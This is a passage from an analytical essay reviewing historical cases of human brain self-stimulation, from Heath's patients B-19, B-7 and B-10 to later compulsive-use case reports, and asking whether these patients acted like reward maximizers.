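For limited periods, the staff gave B-19 a push-button unit that let him choose which of several brain regions to stimulate, and he soon concentrated on the septal region. Heath's *Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man* (1972), as quoted by Scientific American, reports that he pressed 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times on three occasions. Moan and Heath used the pleasure they reported in him to try to change his sexual orientation, so the staff had a reason to want him to find the current pleasant.

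Most retellings cite 1,500 presses, and some turn this into 1,500 an hour. Heath's count was for a three-hour session, so the rate was 500 an hour, or about one press every seven seconds. A rate of 1,500 an hour would bring B-19 much closer to the rats that Olds stimulated at the back of the hypothalamus. If all three sessions lasted three hours, B-19 averaged one press every nine seconds.

The session totals don't show whether he pressed evenly or slowed down towards the end, so they can't show whether he was becoming satiated. They also don't show whether he pressed more each time, as a compulsive user might be expected to, because Heath's wording doesn't make clear that the total of 900 came last.

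The end of a session is better documented. According to a passage from Moan and Heath in BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*, B-19 stimulated himself until he felt an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation, and he "had to be disconnected, despite his vigorous protests". In his own paper, Heath adds that B-19 pleaded to stimulate himself just a few more times. The staff decided when these sessions ended.

Three hours is also a short test compared with Olds's experiments on rats. His rats with electrodes in the forward part of the brain slowed down radically, but only after four to eight hours. If B-19's septal region responded like theirs, the staff took the unit away before he would have begun to tire of it. His protests therefore don't show whether he would have stopped on his own later that day.

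### How well compliance explains B-19

Compliance explains the 2,000 presses much better than it explains B-19's protests. A patient who presses to please the staff should be willing to give the unit back when they ask for it, but B-19 argued with them more than once, even though they had a great deal of power over him.

His choice of site also suggests that the current mattered. With several regions available, he kept going back to one, which we wouldn't expect if he only wanted to cooperate. This resembles the two-lever test in the table, except that the staff may have let him know which region interested them. Heath had long thought of the septal region as a site of pleasure, and a patient surrounded by his colleagues could easily have picked that up. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who criticized this research in his 1973 book *Brain Control*, later accused Heath of a "lack of controls"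 and of reading what he wanted into the data. Giving B-19 a button that delivered no current, without telling him, would have answered much of the criticism of his case.

Even the protests may have been a performance. The treatment required B-19 to find the current intensely pleasant, so by begging for more he was telling his doctors that it worked. He had come to them from police custody, after three years of what Heath called a vagrant's life, and had good reason to want to stay in their favour. Heath also seems to have been likeable, and patients may go further to please a kind doctor. According to Scientific American, many people who watched his films of the sessions saw something of Dr Strangelove in him, but they found him compassionate and almost courtly with his patients.

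B-19 may have resisted to please the staff, but only if he guessed that they would welcome resistance. Pressing the button a lot and describing it warmly would have been a safer way to please them. The more natural reading is that he wanted to continue. He could have wanted that without enjoying it, which is how the neuroscientists Kringelbach and Berridge interpret his case in Scientific American.

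His depression also gave him a reason to continue that involves neither pleasure nor obedience. Kringelbach and Berridge write that stimulation could make Heath's most despairing patients smile, talk and even giggle, but that their symptoms came back when it stopped. Losing the unit may have meant that his depression would return within the hour, and he would have protested just as hard if the current had merely made him feel normal.

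The social explanation accounts for nearly everything that Bishop and colleagues observed with the single lever, where the current seems to have been irrelevant to the pressing. For B-19, it explains at most some of the pressing and some of the enthusiasm in his reports. It can't explain why a patient would freely stop, because neither man did. Bishop's patient kept going until the researchers told him to stop, and B-19 until the staff disconnected him.

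Two sets of sessions don't show what the other patients did in the laboratory, but Heath thought B-19's enthusiasm was unusual. The journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi, who interviewed him for their 1986 book *The 3-Pound Universe*, asked whether people were as compulsive as Olds's rats. Heath said that people who feel good don't stimulate themselves constantly, and that the current has a big effect only when people are depressed. He added that a person's response also depends on experience, memory and sensory input.

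If Heath was right, B-19 was the kind of patient who should press the most. Depression could raise *b* by giving the current something to relieve, and lower *a* by making everything else less appealing. On a good day, the same patient would have less reason to press. But Heath was summing up his clinical impressions about twenty years after the first reports, and B-19's protests can't confirm them, since he was depressed and the staff always took the unit away. Checking the claim would require following patients through good days and bad while they kept a working button.

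## Portable stimulators: button counts over weeks

B-7, the man with narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator with a built-in counter that recorded his presses over seventeen weeks. Delgado describes the counts in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969), an extract from the book that contains his tally of electrode contacts. Because B-7 had the unit with him, he could choose when to press the button, so we can learn more from his pauses than from the end of a three-hour session with B-19.

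Heath's December 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described B-7 and B-10, who had psychomotor epilepsy and electrodes at many more sites than B-7. Its main finding was that patients will stimulate some regions "at a high frequency for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". If that is right, a high button count shows that the patient had some reason to press the button, but not that he enjoyed it.

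### What the counter could record

Heath described the units to Hooper and Teresi in an interview reproduced on HedWeb. The patient wore the stimulator on his belt and could press any of three or four buttons whenever he felt the urge. Each button sent current to an electrode in a different part of his brain, and the device counted the presses for each site.

Several buttons help with the problem with Bishop's single lever, because widely differing counts would suggest that the patient was responding to what the buttons did. Demand effects are still possible, since B-7 presumably knew that Heath would read the counter, although no one was standing over him offering food.

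A counter records the total number of presses but not when they happened. Seventeen weeks contain about 1,900 waking hours for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. Suppose one button's count had reached 20,000 by the end, a number invented for illustration. B-7 could have reached it by pressing about ten times every waking hour, like a man taking regular doses of medicine, or by pressing at B-19's rate of 500 an hour for a total of forty hours, in a few long binges with nothing in between. Only the times of the presses could distinguish these very different patterns of use.

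### What each site did

| Patient and site | How much he pressed | What he felt | Apparent reason for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-7, septal region | More than at any of his other sites | "Good", as if building up to an orgasm that never came; often impatient and anxious | Relief from narcolepsy, pleasure, and perhaps the hope of a climax |
| B-7, midbrain tegmentum | He avoided it | Strongly unpleasant | None |
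| B-10, septal region | At the highest rate, according to Delgado | Enjoyment, often with sexual thoughts | Pleasure |
| B-10, thalamus | At a high rate | Irritation, and a memory that he could almost recall | To bring the memory into focus |

The table's information on the septal region comes from Delgado. Its entries for the tegmentum and the thalamus follow later writers' usual retelling of Heath's paper, so they deserve more caution.

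Accounts disagree about which site B-10 pressed most. Delgado says it was the septal region, as it was for B-7, but the usual retelling says it was the thalamus. Heath's own summary is somewhat more consistent with the retelling. He concluded that patients press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure, and B-10's septal pressing would not have led him to that conclusion because B-10 enjoyed the stimulation. The conclusion must come from either something like the thalamic story or B-7's mixed experience. Delgado was condensing two cases into a few sentences and may have attributed B-7's result to B-10.

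The order matters because it bears on whether pressing rate measures pleasure. If B-10 pressed the irritating thalamic button more than the enjoyable septal one, ranking the sites by pressing rate would give the wrong ranking by pleasure. Researchers studying rats have only pressing rates and similar measures of behaviour, but Heath could also ask his patients how the stimulation felt.

The story of the avoided button is easy to believe, because other patients found stimulation of the same region very unpleasant. Heath told Hooper and Teresi about a man who suddenly wanted to kill one of the doctors when the researchers stimulated his midbrain tegmentum. He returned to normal as soon as they turned off the current, and said he had nothing against the doctor, who just happened to be there.

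The weak-effects explanation predicts that a patient would avoid one button and prefer another, as B-7 did. His behaviour is also some evidence against compliance, because a patient who was merely using the equipment as he thought he should would probably have tried all of it. But weak effects explain why patients neglected certain sites better than they explain why patients took breaks from their favourite one. The septal button was B-7's favourite, and he must have stopped pressing it many times in seventeen weeks, if only to sleep.

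### The half-remembered memory

In the usual account, B-10 said that stimulating his thalamus brought him close to recalling something, and that he kept pressing to make it clear. He didn't describe the stimulation itself as pleasant.

*Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* (Pantis, Togo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 128 sites in the middle of the thalamus in thirty people with focal epilepsy. Stimulation at fifty pulses a second usually changed the patients' conscious experience. This supports B-10's claim that he felt something when he stimulated this part of his brain, though it doesn't show that what he felt was a memory.

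He may well have been wrong about that. Surgeons have known since the late 1930s that stimulating an awake patient's brain occasionally produces what feels like a flashback. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) compares two explanations. Either the current makes real memories easier to retrieve, or it creates a new mental event that the patient mistakes for a memory. Sjöberg adds that the conversation between patient and surgeon can shape how the patient interprets the event.

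If the current only created the feeling of being about to remember, there was no memory for B-10 to recover. Each burst would bring the feeling back and make success seem one press away. That could keep someone pressing for a long time with very little pleasure, until he lost patience or stopped believing there was a memory.

B-10's goals are uncertain because his explanation for pressing the button may not have been the real one. If he pressed it because he wanted to remember, he was using it for something other than the reward signal, though it didn't work. Alternatively, the current may have directly strengthened the habit of pressing, as it does in rats, and B-10 may have come up with a reason when Heath asked him for one. People often give confident but mistaken explanations of their own behavior.

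One could tell these explanations apart by convincing B-10 that the feeling came from the electrode and that there was no memory behind it. If he was pressing the button to remember something, he would then lose interest. If the current had strengthened a habit, he should keep pressing for a while, and if he was maximizing reward, the news would make no difference. Without that test, his own explanation is evidence against reward maximizing, but it is only as reliable as his insight into his own behaviour.

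### The climax that never came

B-7's septal button similarly made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious.

According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported in 1964 that septal stimulation had produced varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients but no orgasms. The region itself does not seem to have been the obstacle, because injecting a chemical there did lead to orgasms. When the Tulane researchers injected acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, into the septal region of two patients with epilepsy, their mood changed from unhappiness to contentment and euphoria. Delgado mentions "orgastic sensations", and Hooper and Teresi describe repeated orgasms for up to thirty minutes.

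B-7 and B-10 each had a button that seemed to bring them closer to something without ever getting them there. By contrast, three contacts in Delgado's tally left patients satisfied for a time. This suggests that the current's ability to satisfy was separate from its ability to attract, and that patients would find it harder to stop using an electrode that only attracted them.

B-7 said that the button made him feel good, and B-10 enjoyed his. Their descriptions suggest some real pleasure and a pull toward more that the pleasure didn't resolve, rather than wanting without liking. Rats can't describe what they feel, and *Bilateral cortical representation* notes that researchers disagree about whether rats that work for septal stimulation feel pleasure or only crave more.

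The two men's "septal" electrodes may also have been in different places. Heath used the word for a strip of tissue near the midline that included the septal nuclei, the inner part of the ventral striatum (the area around the nucleus accumbens) and some of the medial preoptic area. Olds's rats pressed about six times as fast for current in the preoptic area as in the upper septal region, so two "septal" electrodes could have had very different effects.

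### What ended a bout

The button counts have no timestamps, so they don't directly show when a bout of pressing ended. The likely reasons patients stopped have to be inferred from their descriptions of what the current did, and from evidence in other patients and animals.

**Relief of the symptom.** This is the most natural explanation for B-7. Let *d* stand for how drowsy he is, from 0 when he is wide awake to 1 when he is about to fall asleep. A press gives him some amount of reward *h* however he feels, plus relief in proportion to his drowsiness, so the reward from pressing is

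*b* = *h* + *rd*

where *r* is how much the relief is worth to him. As before, he presses when *b* is greater than *a*, the value of the best alternative. Pressing wakes him up, so *d* falls, and he stops when it reaches (*a* − *h*)/*r*. When he becomes drowsier than that, he starts again.

With the invented values *h* = 1, *r* = 4 and *a* = 3, he starts pressing when he is more than halfway to falling asleep. If an enjoyable conversation raises *a* to 4, he waits until he is three-quarters of the way there. If *h* were greater than *a*, he would keep pressing even when wide awake. So it would be most useful to know whether B-7 pressed when he wasn't sleepy, which a counter that gives only totals cannot show.

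A reward maximizer could follow the same rule if relief adds to the reward signal, so pausing for this reason would not show that B-7 cared about anything besides reward.

Relief can also continue long after the current stops. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes a 1967 study in which Gol stimulated the septal region of six patients with severe pain. Their relief lasted from several hours to a full day after the stimulation. Only one patient, who had cancer in the spine and hip, got satisfactory relief and felt no pain while the current was on. The others were more comfortable but still felt pain. A patient whose relief lasted this long could leave a button alone all afternoon because the last press was still working.

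In another series, Schvarcz got partial pain relief in 12 of 19 patients. A weak current eased their pain, and a stronger one also produced well-being and relaxation. If B-7's alertness and pleasure also came at different current strengths, a doctor could have set his unit to keep him awake without giving him much pleasure to seek. This is speculative for narcolepsy, but the value of *h* may depend on who sets the current.

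Stimulation could become less rewarding because the stimulated cells tire or because the person is satiated. Delgado (1965), in *Evolution of Physical Control of the Brain*, gives reasons to doubt that tired cells are the usual cause. Movements evoked from the surface of the brain fade within seconds, and the tissue then needs about a minute's rest, but deeper sites often keep responding for much longer. Researchers stimulated a monkey's putamen, part of the movement system, for over half an hour with no loss of effect. They also stimulated the red nucleus once a minute for fourteen days, about 20,000 times, and it responded reliably throughout. These effects were movements and postures, not rewards, so they are only loosely comparable to self-stimulation.

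The best evidence for satiation, in the sense of a change in the person's interest, still comes from the rats with forebrain electrodes, which slowed down within hours, and the three satisfying contacts in Delgado's tally. Nothing known about B-7 or B-10 resembles either very closely. B-7 complained that he could not get enough, in the sense that the feeling never finished. Satiation would require his interest to wear off over an hour and recover overnight, and the seventeen-week total cannot be used to tell whether it did.

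A patient may stop pressing for some time because the last stimulation is still affecting him, which may look like satiation. Delgado stimulated one part of a cat's amygdala for ten seconds and the cat ate less for minutes afterwards, in one case for three days. He also describes a film of a sad-looking patient who smiled during a brief stimulation and became sad again almost immediately. Ten seconds of stimulation then left the patient in a lasting happy mood.

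B-7's frustration might have made him press more in pursuit of the climax, put the unit aside in disgust, or do both on the same evening. It did not put him off the button for good, because the septal site still had the highest count after seventeen weeks.

The neurosurgeon Tasker reported that septal current also gave patients flushing, tingling and nausea. In a later trial, *Safety and feasibility of nucleus accumbens stimulation in five patients with epilepsy*, doctors stimulated the nucleus accumbens, close to many of Heath's sites, for six months. Two of the five patients developed generalized anxiety disorder. The current may not have caused it, since the trial was small and the patients' psychiatric condition did not get worse overall. The doctors controlled the settings, so the trial did not test how often patients would press a button. Still, the anxiety cases make it less plausible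 that any electrode near the accumbens reliably produces bliss that patients would struggle to resist.

Patients with portable units may stop pressing because they have something better to do. They can eat, talk, work and go out, each of which raises *a*. This is probably the most common reason that people stop doing anything pleasant, and it is the hardest to detect from press counts. Stopping for this reason takes little willpower, since a moderately interesting visitor is enough to interrupt the pressing when *h* is small and the symptom has gone.

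### Whether the button kept B-7 awake

According to Delgado, pressing the septal button greatly relieved B-7's narcolepsy. People with narcolepsy fall asleep involuntarily during the day, so on this evidence the button gave him more time for other things, whereas compulsive users lost their days to pressing a button.

The septal region was a good choice for keeping B-7 awake. Delgado writes that septal stimulation increased alertness in a group of 23 patients with schizophrenia, sometimes along with talkativeness, euphoria or pleasure. Even B-7's frustration may have helped, because impatience and sexual arousal make it harder to fall asleep.

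Other patients also used portable units as treatment. Delgado reports that some mental patients used theirs to treat their own depression "with apparent clinical success". Delgado gives no numbers, and the success can only be called apparent because there was no comparison with a unit that delivered no stimulation.

We know much less about how B-7 spent the hours he gained than about how he felt when he pressed the button. The counter recorded only total presses, so a man who pressed ten times an hour to stay awake at work could have the same total as one who sat at home and pressed in long runs. The relief of his narcolepsy makes the first pattern more likely but doesn't rule out some of the second.

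His choice of button is ambiguous in the same way. If he had wanted only to stay awake, any button that woke him would have been enough, and he chose the one that also felt good. But nearly anyone would do the same, and a person who drinks coffee instead of taking caffeine tablets may still be drinking it to stay awake. Choosing a less pleasant button that woke him better would have shown that B-7 cared about wakefulness itself, but the sites Heath chose may never have given him that option.

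### Heath's remark about mood

Heath said that people don't stimulate themselves constantly "as long as they're feeling good", and that only depressed people respond strongly, in an interview with Hooper and Teresi published 23 years after his paper on the two patients. The interview also gives the inflated rate of 1,500 presses an hour for a patient who is evidently B-19. Either Heath misremembered or the journalists misunderstood him, and both possibilities are reasons to be cautious about an offhand generalization a few paragraphs later. Heath was also answering a popular fear. He recalled Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted LSD, predicting that children would soon be demanding septal electrodes, and he replied, "But it doesn't work that way."

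Heath may have based the remark on watching patients, but it also follows from his theory, so he could have believed it without counting anything. He thought that the brain had a pleasure system and an "aversive system", and that activating either one switched off the other. On that view, stimulation does the most for a person whose aversive system is very active, because someone who already feels fine has little aversive activity to switch off.

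B-7 fits a broader version of the claim than the one Heath gave. Delgado describes him as sleepy, not depressed, yet he pressed the septal button more than any other. If "feeling good" means having no symptom that the current relieves, the remark fits him well. If the claim is that the current has a big effect only on depressed people, his case counts against it, unless the effect on him was not very big.

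B-10 is harder to explain. On the usual account, he pressed his thalamic button at a high rate because of a memory, not because of low mood or illness. Even if the stimulation made him irritable, so that he didn't feel good while pressing, the button itself caused that state, and feeling fine before the first press wouldn't protect a patient from it.

The idea that depressed people can respond strongly has better support. In a film that Heath made in 1969, a woman with a schizoaffective illness lay on a cot with a blank face and a tired, flat voice. At "sixty pulses" she smiled, at "one hundred forty" she giggled, and she told Heath that he must be "hitting some goody place". She couldn't hear the technician in the next room announcing the settings and didn't know when the current was on, so it is less likely that she was performing for the camera. The film doesn't show her receiving the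 same current on a good day for comparison.

*Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* (Neuroskeptic, 2021) describes a more recent case, in which Katherine Scangos and colleagues implanted ten electrodes in a 36-year-old woman with severe depression and evoked a wide variety of emotions. They found that her responses depended partly on the state she was in when the current came on. This supports the principle behind Heath's remark, that an electrode has no fixed reward value for a person. The case doesn't show that low mood makes people press more, because the doctors controlled the current and there was only one patient.

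Depressed patients don't always respond well to stimulation, either. Three of the five epilepsy patients with accumbens electrodes had depressive symptoms before the operation, and these symptoms had disappeared in only one of them after six months of stimulation.

The formula for B-7 can express what the remark would need to be true. Let *d* now stand for how depressed the patient is, and suppose that depression also makes everything else less appealing, so that *a* = *a*₀ − *kd*, where *a*₀ is the value of the best alternative on a good day. The patient presses when

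*d* > (*a*₀ − *h*)/(*r* + *k*)

On a good day *d* is zero, so he presses only if *h* is greater than *a*₀. Heath's claim is, in effect, that most people value the pleasure of the current itself less than the rest of an ordinary day. That is believable for most electrodes, since few contacts in Delgado's tally produced euphoria. It would be wrong for a patient with an unusually rewarding site, or one whose life offered so little that *a*₀ was close to zero.

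It would also fail if pressing didn't bring *d* down. B-7 could stop because the current woke him up and left him no drowsiness to relieve. A patient whose pain or distress returned within seconds, or never fell far enough, would have the same reason to press after a thousand presses as after one. The formula then has no stopping point, even for someone who gets little pleasure from the current.

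## Case reports of compulsive self-stimulation

The woman with the thalamic electrode may have kept stimulating herself because her pain never fell far enough. Portenoy and five colleagues, who published her case in the journal *Pain*, concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which treats illness through permanently implanted electrodes. Her case is the best evidence that a person who controls the current can behave like Olds's rats.

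### The woman with the thalamic electrode

The patient, a 48-year-old woman, had been in pain for more than a decade after an injury. According to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*, she was an alcoholic and sometimes took more opioid painkillers than prescribed. *The Erotic Button*, an online essay about the case, traces the pain to a slipped disc at the base of her spine. Surgeons had removed the back plates of four vertebrae and cut nerve fibres in her spinal cord, without success. Around 1979 they put an electrode in her thalamus, which relieved the pain for six months. Four years later they tried a different part of the thalamus.

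The new target was the nucleus ventralis posterolateralis, which relays touch and pain from the opposite side of the body. The electrode was on the left according to the essay, but on the right according to Portenoy's abstract, which fits the tingling she felt down her left side.

Her pain eased for a few months. Soon after the operation, she also noticed that the current produced erotic sensations. She found them stronger when she left the current on at 75% of its maximum, and she often added short bursts at full strength. Like B-7, she became aroused, but the bursts never brought her to orgasm.

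The patient kept stimulating herself despite episodes of sudden fast heart rhythm and, when the current was at full strength, disturbances in her behaviour and nervous system. At the worst stage, according to the passage in Mind Hacks, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. In the last two years the doctors describe, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, went through periods of compulsive water drinking and was almost completely inactive.

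*The Erotic Button* describes her turning up the dial every few minutes. If that means every three minutes for sixteen hours a day, she did it 320 times a day, or 20 times an hour, while B-19 pressed his button 300 to 500 times an hour. Her current also ran between the bursts, at three-quarters of full strength, so a count of presses alone would make her look like a more moderate user than she was.

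### What the current did to her

Portenoy and colleagues tested the patient with and without stimulation. During stimulation, her vital signs rose, her pupils widened, and the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling. Her verbal abilities got worse, while her ability to work with shapes and space improved. Her blood levels of the stress hormones cortisol and adrenocorticotrophic hormone rose, and her growth hormone level fell.

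The researchers also used positron emission tomography to measure how fast her brain consumed glucose. Without stimulation, the right side of her brain consumed less than the left. Stimulation raised consumption in both halves of the brain and in both thalami, and reversed the imbalance. Her electroencephalogram, a scalp recording of the brain's electrical activity, did not change.

These results rule out a weak effect as an explanation for any of her behavior. They are much less informative about whether she enjoyed the stimulation, because a fast pulse, wide pupils and raised cortisol can accompany either distress or sexual excitement.

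The essay also reports test scores over several years. Her IQ was 99 before and shortly after the operation, but 11 points lower about three years later. Her memory score fell from about 96 to 64, although it rose to 73 when the stimulator was on. The current may have caused the decline, but so may heavy drinking, opioids, two operations on the thalamus or years of inactivity.

Whatever the cause, switching off the stimulator no longer returned her to her state before surgery. Without the current, her memory was poor and her right hemisphere was underactive, and the current partly corrected both. She may have felt worse without it for reasons that had little to do with sex.

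We can use the formula for B-7 to see how this might trap someone. With the invented values from before, he pressed when his symptom *d* was above 0.5. Suppose *d* now stands for the discomfort of being without the stimulator, and that it starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each week of heavy use. In the first weeks she can put the stimulator down, because *d* is still below the threshold. After four weeks *d* is 0.6 and she can't stay away, although the current is no more enjoyable than when she started.

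The evidence that this happened to her is weak. *The Erotic Button* mentions withdrawal symptoms when her family took the device away, but it doesn't describe them, and returning pain would look similar.

### How closely she fits a reward maximizer

The patient accepted an ulcerated finger and a racing heart to keep stimulating herself, which is a better sign of how much she valued the current than the number of presses. The closest comparison is Olds's rats that crossed an electrified grid to reach a lever.

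She also gave up competing goals, as a reward maximizer would, but a far-sighted maximizer would have changed fingers. She behaved more like an agent that wanted the next burst of stimulation than one that wanted the most stimulation over a lifetime.

Her behaviour is mixed evidence on whether she protected her access to the device. She often tampered with the stimulator to get more current than it allowed, which is hard to explain as mere habit. Turning a dial can become automatic, but getting past a built-in limit requires understanding that the limit exists and expecting more current to be better.

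*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) relays an unpublished account of macaques that would not let go of the control that delivered current to their brains. The experimenter was not strong enough to pull it away, so a mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place solved the problem with a motor normally used to retract an aeroplane's landing gear.

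The woman, by contrast, sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break.

### Asking for limits

An agent that cared only about the reward signal might still ask someone to take its stimulator away if the current had stopped working well and a rest would restore its effect. In 1977 Hosobuchi reported on six patients with electrodes in the grey matter around the fluid-filled channels at the centre of the brain. Stimulation relieved their pain, but patients who repeated it indiscriminately developed tolerance to it, and their narcotic painkillers also worked less well. Both treatments regained their effect when the patients abstained from stimulation.

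If the woman developed a similar tolerance to the erotic sensations, her efforts to get a stronger current and her requests for a break could both have served the same goal, as when a drug user stops for a week so that the next dose will be stronger. But she would have had to plan her breaks for the sake of later stimulation, and she ended each of them early. Hosobuchi's patients also had electrodes at a different site, and he measured their tolerance to pain relief, not pleasure. The woman begged her family for help, which more naturally suggests that she wanted to stop.

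People often want different things depending on how close the temptation is. Suppose the patient values a reward of size *A* that is *D* hours away at *A*/(1 + *D*), a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. As an invented example, let a burst of stimulation have size 4 and an evening with her family, three hours later, have size 10. When the burst is available immediately, it is worth 4 to her and the evening is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she turns the dial. A day earlier, the burst is worth 4/25, or 0.16, and the evening 10/28, or about 0.36, so she prefers the evening and has a reason to ask someone to hide the stimulator.

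This would explain both her requests and her demands, but it leaves open what the 4 and the 10 measure. If they are amounts of the reward signal, she was a reward maximizer who could not keep to her own plan, and an evening with her family gave her more of the signal than a burst did, at least after subtracting the anxiety and other bad effects of stimulation. If the 10 also measures how much she cared about her family for its own sake, she wasn't a reward maximizer. Her requests are consistent with both readings, but her reasons for making them might show which is right.

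*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to discuss stimulation and self-control. Frankfurt's main example of someone who lacks autonomy is the "unwilling addict," who wants the drug and also wants not to act on that desire, but acts on it anyway. The woman seems to fit this description. An agent whose only goal was the reward signal could not be unwilling in this sense, because it would have no other goal that could give it a reason to stop pressing the button.

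Her case also doesn't fit the idea that she kept pressing only because each burst created an urge for the next. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe an experiment in which thirsty rats received free stimulation and then chose between water and more stimulation. The rats chose stimulation if they had just received it, and water after a long delay. If the woman's urge had worked the same way, her interest would have faded after her family took the stimulator. Instead, she demanded it back, so something else must have drawn her, such as the memory of the sensations, the return of her pain, or discomfort at being without the current.

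The limits worked only as long as her family enforced them. Having a surgeon disconnect the electrode would have been much harder to undo, and asking for that would have been stronger evidence about which of her desires she endorsed.

### The man with Parkinson's disease

*Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, 2006) describes a man with an electrode in the right subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The man found that switching the stimulator off and on gave him a "morphine-like" sensation, and according to Mind Hacks he became quite fond of it.

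The feeling seems to have come from the current starting, since he would otherwise have had no reason to switch it off. By repeatedly switching the current off and on, he made a continuous treatment more like Heath's button, though this briefly interrupted his treatment each time.

Unless he gave up something important for the sensation or fought to keep his access to it, his behavior shows only that he liked it, which is far from compulsion and doesn't distinguish a reward maximizer from an ordinary person. His case shows that people can find a rewarding use for a device their doctors intended for something else, but it is weak evidence that they become unable to stop.

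Subthalamic stimulation can also weaken self-control in general. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery, attacked medical staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of stimulation, and an antipsychotic drug controlled his symptoms. A patient in that state might overuse even a mildly pleasant stimulator, so heavy use would be weak evidence of how rewarding the current was.

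Such problems don't seem to be the usual result. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a 2026 review, finds that subthalamic stimulation tends to go with fewer of the disorders, such as compulsive gambling, that dopamine drugs can cause. Some patients do develop addictive behaviours for the first time after surgery, probably because electrodes are badly placed or doctors don't reduce the dopamine drugs enough. In one 12-month study, patients who had surgery did not differ significantly from those who had not, and lower drug doses largely explained the early improvement.

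### Other sites and other patients

Doctors have also unexpectedly produced reward by stimulating other sites, including the area around the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Patients stimulated there and elsewhere felt cheerful, alert, comfortable, relaxed or satisfied. Some patients who controlled their own stimulators used them all day or at full strength, and a few continued until they had convulsions.

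The patients who had convulsions resemble the woman with the ulcerated finger. A far-sighted reward maximizer would keep the current too low to cause a seizure, because it can't press a button during one. These patients either did not know the risk or could not resist going further. In either case, their behavior looks more like short-sighted pursuit of the next burst than a plan to get as much stimulation as possible.

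Portenoy's patient was also not the only person to have sexual effects from thalamic stimulation. io9 mentions a man with a thalamic implant for Tourette's syndrome who got erections when he stimulated himself. io9 also predicted that Portenoy's patient would not remain an outlier as implants became more common. The man's case does little to confirm this, since erections are not evidence of compulsive self-stimulation.

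### How rare compulsive use is

Pain patients with home stimulators are the best group for estimating how often people become compulsive, because they had the device for long periods and could use it unsupervised. But the series are small; Richardson and Akil's had thirty patients. If one patient in fifty became compulsive, a series of thirty would have about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of including no cases. Even finding no cases among thirty would not rule out a true rate of almost 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

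Adding the fourteen people with long-term thalamic implants for nerve pain and Hosobuchi's six patients brings the total to fifty. If all fifty used their stimulators normally, the upper limit falls to about 6%. We can't be sure they did, because doctors who measure pain relief may not notice how many hours a patient spends using the stimulator. Compulsive use is probably uncommon among such patients, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it affects one in twenty or one in a thousand.

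Published cases are a poor guide to how often patients become compulsive, because doctors tend to write up the striking ones. Suppose that 1,000 patients controlled their own stimulators and ten became compulsive. If doctors published half of the compulsive cases and a tenth of the others, readers would find five compulsive patients and 99 ordinary ones. Compulsive use would seem to affect nearly 5% of patients instead of 1%.

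Missed cases, on the other hand, make the estimate too low. The woman told her doctors about the erotic sensations soon after the operation, but *The Erotic Button* reports that they were not alarmed. A patient who was embarrassed about such sensations, or afraid of losing the stimulator, might have said nothing.

Deep brain stimulation in later decades provides less evidence on this than the number of patients suggests, because doctors usually control the settings. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients. Seven had periods of unusually high mood and energy after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. The periods lasted about two days. Most enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their high spirits a bit too much.

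These patients could not raise the voltage themselves, even if they wished to. Given the chance, a few might have raised it every two days, and others might have decided they had enough. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik, in Tübingen, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts on a man with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens and asked him at each one how well, anxious or tense he felt. The doctor chose which setting the man went home with.

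### What separates compulsive users from the rest

| Patient | Electrode | Control | Reason for treatment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portenoy's patient | Sensory thalamus | Continuous current with a dial | Chronic pain | All day at the worst stage |
| Morgan's patient | Subthalamic nucleus | Continuous current that he switched off and on | Parkinson's disease | Repeated switching for the sensation |
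| Twelve patients with lasting relief from thalamic implants | Sensory thalamus | Home stimulator | Nerve pain | Regular, with full or partial relief |
| B-7 | Septal region and others | Portable unit with buttons | Narcolepsy | Repeated over seventeen weeks, with relief |
| B-19 | Septal region and others | Push buttons for limited periods | Depression and epilepsy | Heavy until staff removed the unit |

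The electrode's target alone can't explain the woman's behaviour, since surgeons aimed at the same part of the thalamus in other pain patients, who got regular relief and, as far as anyone reported, did not spend their days stimulating themselves. Her electrode may have been slightly off target or excited passing fibres that theirs missed. Her erotic sensations suggest that the current reached something that most pain patients' currents did not, but they don't show what that was.

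How the current was delivered may have mattered more. Pallikaras and Shizgal point out that in self-stimulation experiments each delivery depends on something the animal does, whereas doctors who treat depression by stimulating the pathway along the hypothalamus usually deliver the current continuously, whatever the patient does. A constant current gives the patient no particular action to repeat. The woman and the man with Parkinson's both had continuous current, but both found a way to increase it suddenly, she with the dial and he with the switch. A stimulator that changed its output only gradually might have removed the attraction for him and perhaps reduced it for her.

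But a device that responds to every press is not enough to produce compulsion, or B-7 would probably have become compulsive too. Time and privacy also matter. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes the 1963 experiment by Bishop and colleagues, in which a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures and the researchers kept changing which ones his lever and button activated. This gave him little chance to learn which setting he liked best. The woman had months at home with the same electrode and dial, and only her family to stop her.

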